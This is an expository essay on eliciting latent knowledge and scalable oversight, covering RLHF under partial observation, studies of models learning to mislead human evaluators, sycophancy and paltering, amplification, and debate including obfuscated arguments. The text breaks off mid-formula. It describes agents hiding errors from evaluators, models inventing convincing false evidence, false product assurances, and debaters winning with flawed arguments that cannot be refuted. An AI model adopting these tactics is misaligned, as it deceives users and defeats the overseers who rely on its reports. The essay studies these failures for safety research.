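Suppose, for illustration, that a working installation is worth 10 points, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a concealed failure −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If installations succeed half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 2.5 points on average, and one that hides them earns 2. But if the evaluator thinks an empty log has only a 10 percent chance of concealing a failure, and otherwise means no attempt was made, it will score a concealed failure at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to earn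 4.7 points on average, so training will teach the agent to hide them.

An evaluator who puts the chance of concealment at 90 percent removes the incentive to hide errors, since hiding them now appears to earn only 2.3. But suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a Python package, and the log shows nothing when the installation succeeds. The agent could instead produce a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. If the evaluator takes the empty log to mean that the agent skipped the task, training favours the long one.

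Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with one that is truly best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, on average, the evaluator overestimates its results by more than the best policy's, and it also looks better. It shows *overjustification* if the evaluator underestimates its results by less than the best policy's, but its real results are worse. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. In those cases, if RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly best to one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

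An evaluator who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about its consequences would judge it correctly even without a log. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it shows that the harm comes from the evaluator's mistaken beliefs about what the agent does out of sight, not from the missing log alone.

Even if developers knew exactly what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, they might still be unable to correct for this. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, developers can learn only their average value from the comparisons. A value of 10 for each fits the data, but so does 0 for the installation that doesn't discard errors and 20 for the one that does. A policy trained on the second pair of values would discard errors every time,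 and more comparisons of the same kind would never rule that pair out.

Theorem 5.2 gives the general condition. Let B be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, and let Γ be the matrix that turns rewards for individual states into values for whole sequences of events. Comparisons determine the true values, up to a constant, if and only if

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

The left-hand side contains every change to the values that some set of state rewards could produce and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. If zero is the only such change, developers can recover the true values. They can in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one.

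Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the true values undetermined. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the AI about the parts of the situation that affect the reward, and note the similarity to ELK. An honest answer to "did the installation fail?" would settle both examples, but developers would have to interpret the AI's beliefs instead of modeling the evaluator's.

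### Evidence that approval can rise without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs.

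For the passages, they trained models with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check code with a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 evaluators judged answers about the passages, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged programs, with ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

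| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so the evaluators had not become lazy. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their code was harder to read, and faulty programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

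A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakens the results for the passages. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story the questions were about, and that the model being trained saw only its beginning. GPT-4o rated between 86 and 88 percent of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original set-up, the model learned to give the same answer letter almost every time.

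Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in the general-reward setting with a newer model, the full text and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but went back to the incomplete text, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study or the other two settings. The original team told them it had limited the information deliberately, since human judges often lack the full text.

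The missing text also matters for the argument about elicitation, because a model that has not read the relevant part of a story has no latent knowledge of the answer, though it may learn to bluff. Most of the passage results are therefore about persuasion rather than a gap between what a model knows and what it says.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate a marketplace where an assistant helps a user choose a product. The user can see only the price, while the assistant may also have a table of features. The researchers varied what the table showed for the cheapest product on the feature the user had asked for, and compared models before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

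When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 percent of the time after. When the table did not show whether the product had the feature, false assurance rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48 percent increase.

The larger number comes from cases where the model didn't know, so the 67.9 percent is better evidence of unreported knowledge. Liang and colleagues also asked the models about the feature in multiple-choice form and used the probability of each answer as a measure of belief. These beliefs stayed largely intact after RLHF, but what the models told users depended on them much less, as the argument for dependence predicts. Eliciting the beliefs was easy here, because a plain multiple-choice question was enough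 to reveal them. The model could also read the answer in its prompt, whereas the SmartVault's predictor has to work out for itself that someone has tampered with the camera.

Misleading truths also became more harmful after RLHF. An assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. This tactic, called paltering, would pass a sentence-by-sentence accuracy check. Each instance reduced the value users got from their decisions by an estimated 0.49 points before RLHF and 0.89 points after.

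Evidence about larger commercial models is less controlled. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in production systems. But they attribute those cases to training on users' feedback, which differs from paid annotators' judgements. Shapira and colleagues describe most of the evidence on sycophancy after RLHF as observational, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from the raters, the reward model or the optimisation. A model may also flatter a user without knowing that the user is wrong.

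### Telling the model who is judging

If evaluators will make mistakes, developers could at least tell the model what kind of evaluator is judging it. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want. The method works with both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples.

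In their arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. Half of the users' answers were wrong. Correcting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with it earned s points, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", from 33 percent for the lowest s to 100 percent for the highest. At test time the label was set to 0 percent.

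With no labels, the model was right 51.5 percent of the time, about what it would get by agreeing with everyone. With labels in random order, it was right 48.4 percent of the time. With the correct labels, average accuracy was 73.8 percent, and the rate at which the model agreed with wrong answers (the false-positive rate) fell from 47.9 to 21.6 percent. The average accuracy combines six training runs in which the model learned to follow the label closely with three in which it remained sycophantic.

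The reward explains why labels could help. Across all the training examples, agreeing with a wrong answer and correcting it both earned 1 point on average, so a model without labels had no reason to correct anyone. A model with labels could learn that flattery earned more than the truth when suggestibility was above about 67 percent, and less when it was below that. Given the 0 percent label, the model had to extend a pattern it had seen, which is easier than reporting facts that no evaluator in training could check.

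In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on slanted political articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for writing under the label "UNBIASED". An AI grader judged 64.8 percent of response pairs to be even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after training without labels. The original model, before any fine-tuning on the slanted articles, scored 82.0 percent with the same request, so the labels undid part of the damage from bad data. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result as evidence only of the direction of the effect.

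Harris and colleagues present the method as a way to draw on what a model knows about an ideal evaluator, and discuss two objections. One is that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly, and the model will then learn from the wrong description. They reply that it is easier to describe the feedback accurately than to give perfect feedback. That seems right for a known weakness such as suggestibility. It is much less convincing for the replica diamond, because a developer who could describe that blind spot could also correct the rating.

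The model might also disbelieve the label. After training with real evaluators of limited ability, it might interpret "an evaluator who knows everything" as the best evaluator it thinks the developers could actually employ. It would then still be a human simulator, but it would simulate a more capable human. Harris and colleagues expect the model to take such descriptions seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

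### Checkable rewards, better tools and outcome data

A more practical response is to replace evaluators' impressions with mechanical checks. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and a test suite runs the code regardless of what the programmer wrote in the comments. With rewards like these, the developer doesn't need to ask the model whether its answer is right. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a reward favours bad answers, somebody has specified the check wrongly, whereas a reward model trained on people's preferences can favour bad answers because it has learned those preferences accurately.

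Some of the strongest evidence for this objection comes from studies that seem to support the need for elicitation. When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. Chandna and colleagues raised accuracy by 23 points with a newer model and the full story, and their comparison with the shortened text shows that much of the gain came from the extra information. Neither improvement required extracting anything from inside a model. To reduce cost, Lang and colleagues mention combining many judgements based on partial observation with a few based on full observation.

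Outcome data can help with failures that users discover later. A user who tries to run a program that needs CUDA will discover the hidden failure, and a buyer will notice that a phone doesn't support 5G. If developers collect feedback at that point instead of straight after the conversation, false assurances no longer lead to good feedback.

An automatic check covers only what its designer thought to include. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the reward came from an automatic test rather than a person's judgment. Training still produced programs that passed the two simplest tests and failed others. The problems came with an average of 34 tests, and running more of them would have caught those programs. But even a fuller suite wouldn't necessarily catch code that gives the right outputs while sending a user's files to a stranger. And nobody has a test suite for whether a legal summary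 is fair or a novel security plan is safe.

Feedback based on outcomes can fail for different reasons. Some outcomes arrive too late to be useful in training, such as the collapse of a risky fund after ten good years. Others never become visible. For example, the owner of a good enough replica may go on believing that it is the diamond. Developers learn about even visible outcomes through instruments or reports, which a capable system may be able to influence. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and also tells the owner how well the assets are doing. They leave this case out of their analysis, which assumes that the AI's actions affect what the evaluator sees only by changing the world.

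Better tools therefore reduce the number of tasks on which developers need elicitation, perhaps by a lot for current products. The remaining tasks are the ones where checking is expensive, slow or open to interference. Christiano and colleagues built the SmartVault example to have all three features.

### How far RLHF depends on elicitation

RLHF doesn't require a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT without one, and evaluators can supply a useful reward when they can see what matters.

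Developers train the reward model to predict what people will prefer, including when those people are mistaken, so it is a human simulator by design. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

On tasks where the AI sees more than its evaluators, elicitation is arguably the difficulty that remains when everything else works. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, evaluators whose choices follow the formula and a policy that maximises its reward perfectly, and their agent still learns to hide errors. Evaluators need some way to learn what happened, which could be an honest answer from the agent or an unedited log, if people can get one and have time to read it.

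## Amplification and knowledge that does not break into steps

An evaluator with ten minutes to judge a summary of a 60-page contract would do better with 60 assistants who each read one page. Amplification uses copies of the model being trained as these assistants. If the model knows something the evaluator doesn't, a copy might provide it when asked the right question. This works only if the knowledge comes in pieces that a person can ask for and put together.

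### How the loop runs

In the 2018 amplification paper, Christiano and colleagues run four processes side by side.

1. A person, H, takes a question and puts a fixed number of subquestions to the current model, X, one after another. H then composes an answer, and the system records each of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to choose subquestions and combine replies as H would.
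3. H′ takes over H's role, and the team of H′ and X answers many more questions.
4. X learns to predict the team's answers.

H′ saves the person's time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which takes far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions. In the toy tests, the hand-coded program that stood in for H handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. But amplification roughly doubled the computation per question and took somewhat more training steps.

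One of the tasks used a permutation of 64 items, which assigns each item a successor. The question was which item you reach from a given start after k steps, for k up to 63. To find where 32 steps lead, H asks where 16 steps lead, then where another 16 lead from there. The team can look up single steps. X begins by answering at random, so at first the team gets only two-step and three-step questions right, because these need only lookups. X learns to copy those answers, which the team can then use to answer questions of four to seven steps, and so on up to 63.

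By the end of training, X answers questions directly. It need not follow H's steps and may have found shortcuts that treat each question as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be very inefficient. But it also means the trained X may reach its answers in ways H has never seen.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification and writes the team as Amp(M), where M is the model. In one of its proposals, Amp(M) also oversees M as a safeguard whenever M's imitation target changes.

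### Splitting a real question

Christiano and colleagues' amplification paper gives the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost can be split into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. The maintenance question can be split further, into estimating each category of cost and finding comparable projects. Somebody also has to decide how much a shorter journey is worth, and the hope is that X learns such value judgements from how H combines the answers.

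The toy tests provide no evidence on whether people can split questions like this one, because a program did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues make the case mostly by analogy with human organisations, which often outperform individuals. A team of copies of X has an easier job in some respects, because it needs to do only slightly better than one copy to give X something to learn from, and its members have no careers or rivalries to distract them.

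That is persuasive for transit design, which planners already divide up in much this way, but less so for skills that people can't explain. Most people can recognise a friend in a photograph, but they would do worse if they had to work from separate reports on the nose, the chin and the distance between the eyes. On a task like that, the team adds nothing to what a single copy can do, so the loop stops improving X. A model can still become very good at recognising faces by training directly on photographs.

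### How errors spread

A wrong reply to one subquestion can spoil the whole answer. In the permutation task, for example, going 64 steps takes 64 lookups, and all of them must be right. Lookups never failed in the experiment, but if each were right 99 percent of the time and mistakes were independent, the chance of reaching the right item would be 0.99^64, or about 53 percent.

| Steps | Chance that every lookup is right |
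|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 96% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 32 | 72% |
| 64 | 53% |

For all 64 steps to be right 99 percent of the time, each lookup could fail only about once in 6,400 tries. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. The team using X was slightly less accurate at one level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right at once.

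Many questions are less sensitive to a single error. If one of 64 cost estimates for the transit system is 10 percent too high, the better design will probably still win. H can also build in checks. For questions about the distance between two points in a network, the program tested whether the first point X proposed on the route was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

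Asking several copies the same question helps if their mistakes are random. Suppose three copies do each lookup and the majority decides. A lookup then goes wrong only if at least two copies fail, which happens about three times in 10,000, and the chance of getting all 64 lookups right rises from 53 to 98 percent.

Suppose instead that the model always gets a particular 1 percent of subquestions wrong. For example, it might assume that normal-looking footage is genuine, and so be wrong whenever a thief has replaced the camera feed. Three copies of the model, or 300, will all give the same wrong answer. If such subquestions turn up at random, 47 percent of the 64-part questions will still contain at least one.

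They might not occur at random. If they all fall within the same few burglaries, the team will get most answers right and a few thoroughly wrong. This improves the average, but a system that searches for highly rated plans will tend to find those few cases.

Training reduces random mistakes more than systematic ones. Random mistakes vary from one example to the next, so X mostly learns the team's usual answer. A systematic mistake is part of that answer, so X learns it too, and the next team builds on it.

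Better elicitation would help only if X does track the false feed and still replies that the footage is genuine.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano and other researchers discussed this case before the ELK report, under the name "informed oversight". In *informed oversight*, a short page on LessWrong, agent A picks an action y with real value U(y), and agent B gives it a score B(y). The goal is for B(y) to be an efficient estimate of U(y) from A's perspective, which roughly means that A has no information that would let it predict which way the score will be wrong.

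Suppose A paints pictures and B rewards originality. A copies a painting that B has never seen, and B gives the copy 9 out of 10. A can tell that the picture is a copy and would put its real value at 1. Because A can expect B to overrate the copy by 8 points, training A to get high scores will teach it to plagiarise.

Showing B everything that A sees won't always fix this. An agent guarding a computer network and its human overseer may read the same settings file, but only the agent may recognise that one line will let an attacker in.

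B could draw on everything A knows by examining A's reasoning as well as its action. B would first have to understand something about how A works inside, and *informed oversight* favors methods that assume little about this. But B wouldn't need to understand A fully. Someone who fits a straight line to house prices may have no idea how the software does it, but can still read everything the line captures about prices from its slope and intercept. Nobody can read a large network's knowledge from its parameters in the same way.

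Amplification seems to avoid the problem, because the overseer is a team that includes copies of the model. If M exploits a fact that no human overseer knows, the copies of M inside Amp(M) have that fact too, so H only needs to ask them for it.

A copy's reply, however, depends on its training. X got a low loss by predicting what the team would say. Suppose earlier teams couldn't tell that the line in the settings file was dangerous. When someone asked whether such a file was safe, the best prediction was "yes". A copy can then know about the danger, in ARC's sense, and still answer as a human simulator would. Adding more copies doesn't help, since they all learned from the same teams.

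How serious this is depends on where X gets its knowledge. Training only on the team's answers would do little to teach X facts that the team never uses, so X would be honest largely because it was ignorant. But a language model already has knowledge from earlier training on huge amounts of text. Christiano and colleagues also expected that, in many important applications, developers would turn the team's judgements into a reward function and train X to maximise it. A model trained this way can learn to use any fact that raises its score, including facts about what the team tends to overlook.

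### When gradient descent learns more cheaply than people

The ELK report by Christiano and colleagues sets these worries aside by assuming that amplification, debate or some similar method provides honest AI assistants that do science. "Science" here means all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment.

With these assistants, the trusted operator who tries to fool the vault's observers can stage and correctly label episodes of tampering that rely on physics no unaided person knows. A reporter that imitates an unaided person mislabels these episodes, so it no longer gets a perfect score.

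The breaker's counterexample is that the predictor may learn things with less computation than people need. Gradient descent can make any change that improves the predictor's forecasts, whereas people, even with AI assistants, change their minds through arguments and experiments they understand. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might well take much less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

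Suppose that gradient descent teaches the predictor 1,000 ways in which electronic hardware can fail. Assistants with a similar computing budget teach people 900 of them. The operator stages tampering that uses those 900, and a reporter that imitates the assisted operator answers every question correctly. Later, the vault's search picks a plan that relies on one of the other 100. The reporter answers that the diamond is safe, and neither the people nor their assistants notice anything wrong.

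In this story, the assistants tell people everything they have found, but they haven't found what the predictor has. Only the reporter lies, at the end. Nobody hides a flaw inside an obfuscated argument, as can happen in debate.

ARC has no measurements showing that the gap exists. Christiano and colleagues call it plausible, and they allow that science might be more efficient for some kinds of knowledge. In the game between builder and breaker, the breaker needs only one kind of knowledge that favours gradient descent. Forecasting what will happen with real systems requires knowing more, in particular whether the missing knowledge is relevant to tampering, since a model that knows more than people do about protein folding does not threaten a diamond for that reason.

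### Imitative generalization and its counterexample

Imitative generalization is based on the idea that if gradient descent is a good way to learn about the world, perhaps people could use it to improve their own beliefs. Christiano and colleagues describe this approach as even more speculative than amplification or debate.

Let z be a change that people could make to their picture of the world. For example, they might accept a rule that reading one memory address over and over corrupts the address beside it. A model learns to forecast what people, with their assistants, would predict if they accepted z. A search then looks for the z that makes those predictions as accurate as possible:

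z* = the z that maximises accuracy(people's predictions after accepting z).

People adopt the rule z* without running the experiments that would otherwise have led them to it, then use it to operate the vault and label the results. If the search uses as much computation as training the predictor did, it may find rules as good as the predictor's, including rules that cover the 100 hardware failures the assistants missed.

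The breaker's answer is ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that z* will add some facts about transistors without changing people's ideas of "diamond" and "robber". But the most accurate z might replace those ideas entirely with a vast network of variables, none of which stands for a diamond. People who adopted it could predict every pixel on the screen and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond.

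An AI might think about atoms where people think about solid objects, although Christiano and colleagues doubt that such a purely physical mismatch is likely. It might also make long-range forecasts from alien principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions. They already had some reason for this worry in 2021, when researchers could understand some of the computation inside large language models but could not understand a good deal of it.

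People might still be able to work out what the network means. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the program, enough computing power to run it, and a way to turn it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program. But by watching it run, people might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it.

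Christiano and colleagues want to explain how people would recognise the match for any network they might receive, rather than rely on it being obvious. Until someone can explain this, people are back to labelling the cases they understand and hoping to get a direct translator, which is why ARC turned to penalties on reporters.

Christiano came to the subject differently, while thinking about the more ominous possibility that gradient descent produces a competent agent with its own goals. One response was to use imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent. But if the agent's goal is simple in its own terms and obscure in human terms, people could know everything it knows and still be unable to tell whether its plans are dangerous.

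In 2021 he and his co-authors could not say whether matching the two sets of concepts made up 50 percent of the remaining difficulty of ELK or only 5 percent. Their other main concern was predictors that contain learning or goal-directed processes of their own. They had a rough hope of handling these by applying ELK again to the inner process, but thought this would be hard to judge until they understood the mismatch better.

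### Paying more for an honest vault

The AlphaFold counterexample concerns how much computation this strategy requires. With honest assistants and enough computation, people might learn everything the predictor knows. But training the assistants could take far more computation than training the vault's AI, and ARC rejects the strategy because a solution to ELK has to be competitive.

That is a strange reason to reject it if the aim is to protect a diamond. The owner isn't competing with other diamond owners. If a vault that doesn't mislead its owner costs five times as much as one that might, the owner should still pay for it, because the cheaper vault could lose the diamond. The owner could also stop using an opaque system to choose the plans. Copies of a model could break each plan into parts that people understand, and the vault could carry out only the plans that pass review.

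The objection is good and fits the text. Christiano and colleagues mention other possible problems with amplification and debate, but they grant that someone may solve them. The only counterexample they develop at this point in the game depends on the resources required.

But the owner does have a competitor, the thief. If thieves use AI trained the easier way, a vault limited to plans people can understand may be honest and still lose the diamond. Companies and governments could face the same problem with their rivals.

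The amount of extra computation also matters. In a short post on the Alignment Forum, Vivek Hebbar uses "alignment tax" for an overhead of between 1 percent and 100 times the computation, when several developers keep competing. He says alignment isn't solved if an aligned system needs between 2 and 25 orders of magnitude more computation than an unaligned one. Suppose the unaligned system costs $1 billion to train. Multiplying the cost by five gives $5 billion, which a rich developer or a government might pay. Ten orders of magnitude would bring it to $10 billion billion, which nobody could pay. ARC's counterexample is compatible with either figure, so it doesn't establish whether the objection succeeds in practice.

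Even unlimited computation might not be enough. People with assistants could work for a million years and still miss some fact that gradient descent finds. Assuming that they would eventually find every such fact is close to assuming that ELK is solved. The assistants also have to learn from a finite amount of data, so they might go wrong on unfamiliar cases as the reporter does. These failures are harder to describe precisely than the problem of needing too much computation, so ARC has a reason to discuss that problem first, even if it isn't the only obstacle.

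Allowing more computation may not make a solution easier to find. A method guaranteed to need no more than a million times the original computation would be a major advance, but it might be about as hard to find as one guaranteed to need no more than ten times.

When plans are broken into readable parts, a lot depends on what training rewards. Developers could reward each step for being good reasoning and accept whatever plan comes out. People would then understand why the plan should work, but the vault could use only knowledge that such reasoning can reach. Or developers could reward the steps for leading to good outcomes. The vault might then become more capable, but the plan's success might depend on something no reader could see, even if every step read like sensible English.

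Not every form of amplification requires a solution to ELK. The 2018 tests ran without one, and the method might work well for transit design and other questions whose parts people already know how to ask about. When the assistants are honest but can't feasibly find out everything the model knows, elicitation is the remaining difficulty. A solution to ELK comes closer to being necessary when the team rewards or inspects a model that knows more than its copies will report, because the team's judgment can then be wrong in ways the model can predict.

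## Debate as a user of elicited knowledge and as a way to elicit it

A copy of the model in an amplification team may know that a settings file is dangerous but have no reason to mention it. Debate gives it a reason by adding an opponent. If one debater calls the file safe, the other can win by pointing to the dangerous line. Both debaters are copies of one model, so each should know roughly what the other knows.

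This makes debate seem like a way to elicit knowledge. It can also seem to need elicitation before it can work, because the judge hears only what the debaters choose to say and has to decide whether to believe it. Each description is right for some kinds of knowledge.

### How a short debate can settle a long argument

A debate follows only one line of argument. In the holiday example, an agent that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because its opponent's proposal of Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. Good debaters should steer towards the point that decides the question, so that the judge can answer it without hearing every other argument.

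Irving and colleagues illustrate the power of debate with the task of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 95 and 73, so if her two numbers add up to 169, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, names a half she counted wrong, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. For a range up to a trillion, they would need about 40 rounds. The judge does some addition and checks one number, and Alice's best strategy is to give the right count at the start.

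Complexity theory makes the point more general. Let q be a question and H a judge who can check a short argument quickly. One debater alone can establish any answer that has an argument x the judge will accept:

∃x H(q, x).

With an opponent who may reply with any y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which means that some argument survives every possible reply. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. That is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the solution would take an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect real models to reach it.

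The analogy gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. A real debater might not.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge network that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. Without that rule, the honest player won only 74.4 percent of the time, because the liar could change its story during the game. Neither player could lie about a pixel, and the researchers told the honest player to argue for the right digit. The experiment therefore shows that this judge could usually recognise the truth when a player argued for it, but it provides no evidence about whether a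 model would choose to argue for the truth.

In the full game, the debaters may defend any answer, including the same one, and neither is rewarded for lying in itself. Proponents hope that honesty will still win because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a debater can make a false argument that convinces the judge 70 percent of the time when nobody answers it, or a true but more technical one that convinces the judge 55 percent of the time. Without an opponent, training favours the false argument. If a good reply cuts the false argument's success to 20 percent and the true argument's to 50, training favours the true one. If the reply cuts them to 60 and 50, training still favours the false argument, and the debaters will learn to lie.

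*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) already asked whether the claim about lies holds for statements that aren't easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are.

### Two barristers in the SmartVault

Debate has since grown into a family of training procedures. One of them works like this:

1. A model produces two outputs for the same task.
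2. Two copies of the model argue about which output is better, each defending one of them.
3. A judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy and penalises the losing one.
4. The two outputs become a preference pair, like a contractor's choice in RLHF, for training the model on the original task.

The aim of training with debate is a reward that the model cannot exploit and that is as accurate as the debaters' abilities allow. A debater assigned an output to defend has an incentive to praise it whatever its merits, so this version relies on the debate to reveal what the judge needs to know. If the first debater can choose which output to defend, it also has an incentive to choose the better one. Developers could run the same kind of debate after training to examine suspicious actions. Even a perfect reward wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike the training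 examples.

Debate seems to suit the SmartVault well. One debater argues for approving a plan and the other argues against it. If the plan would put a screen in front of the camera and let a thief take the diamond, the opposing debater only has to say so. Nobody needs to train a reporter or find the part of the predictor that represents the diamond.

Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs evidence the debaters cannot fake. Two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the vault example, the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there, so a debater can't use it to show the judge which is true.

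One debater could point to the step in the plan that moves the screen. If the judge can follow that step, debate has elicited something the judge had missed. But if the plan relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows, the best evidence is the predictor's own computation. The debater would then have to argue that a huge network of variables describes the world well and implies that the diamond is gone. The judge can't follow that argument, and the other debater can make one for the opposite conclusion that is just as hard to follow.

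A judge could disbelieve anything incomprehensible, but the result would depend on the default. Rejecting plans that nobody can justify in plain terms keeps the vault safe but rules out every plan too complicated for people to understand, while accepting plans unless someone raises a comprehensible objection lets the thief through.

Suppose people can read short extracts from the predictor's picture of events. Some extracts make a plan look safe, others make it look dangerous, and there may be no short argument that shows which ones matter. Debate relies on the debaters to find the right extract and convince the judge that it is right. ELK requires only honest answers to questions that people already know how to ask, such as whether there is a screen in front of the camera.

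Debaters who could question the predictor in this way could use its answers as evidence. Such a debate would require ELK first, but it would help with the AlphaFold counterexample of Christiano and colleagues.

### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can say where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that it arose without prompting in earlier debate experiments.

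Their illustration also uses primes. A fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. Anyone with a calculator can also find the factors of a small number such as 8,633 (89 and 97), but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each.

Suppose Alice claims that such a product is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these claims must be false. But to win he has to pick an interval that does contain a factor. If he picks one that doesn't, Alice divides it further, and her claims about the smaller intervals are all true.

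If Alice makes 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and Bob can only choose at random, he finds the flaw 1 percent of the time. If each subclaim splits into another 100, his chance of following the flaw down both levels is one in 10,000. A model trained on the results will learn that it can win with arguments of this kind.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, so perhaps an honest debater should say that the argument has a flaw he can't locate. But a dishonest debater can say the same about any long and correct argument. Complicated truths can't win if the judge believes the complaint, and complicated falsehoods can win if the judge ignores it.

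Alice knows that her number isn't prime, so a solution to ELK that covered the original question would get her to say so, and the debate would end at once. Asking her which interval contains the factor wouldn't help, because she doesn't know. The debate goes wrong because its rules give Bob credit only for locating the flaw, so he can't use what he does know.

A judge who suspected Alice could also run the Miller–Rabin test, but many claims can't be checked so quickly. For example, a model may have good reason to think that a 5,000-line program contains a bug without having a quick way to prove it.

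Three of the same researchers had earlier proposed a remedy called doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computation, but a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Writing everything out gives up the main attraction of debate, that the judge looks at only a small part of the argument.

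### Prover-estimator debate

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues now propose, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
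3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the main claim of the next round.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In each round Alice receives

weight × direction × (outcome − p),

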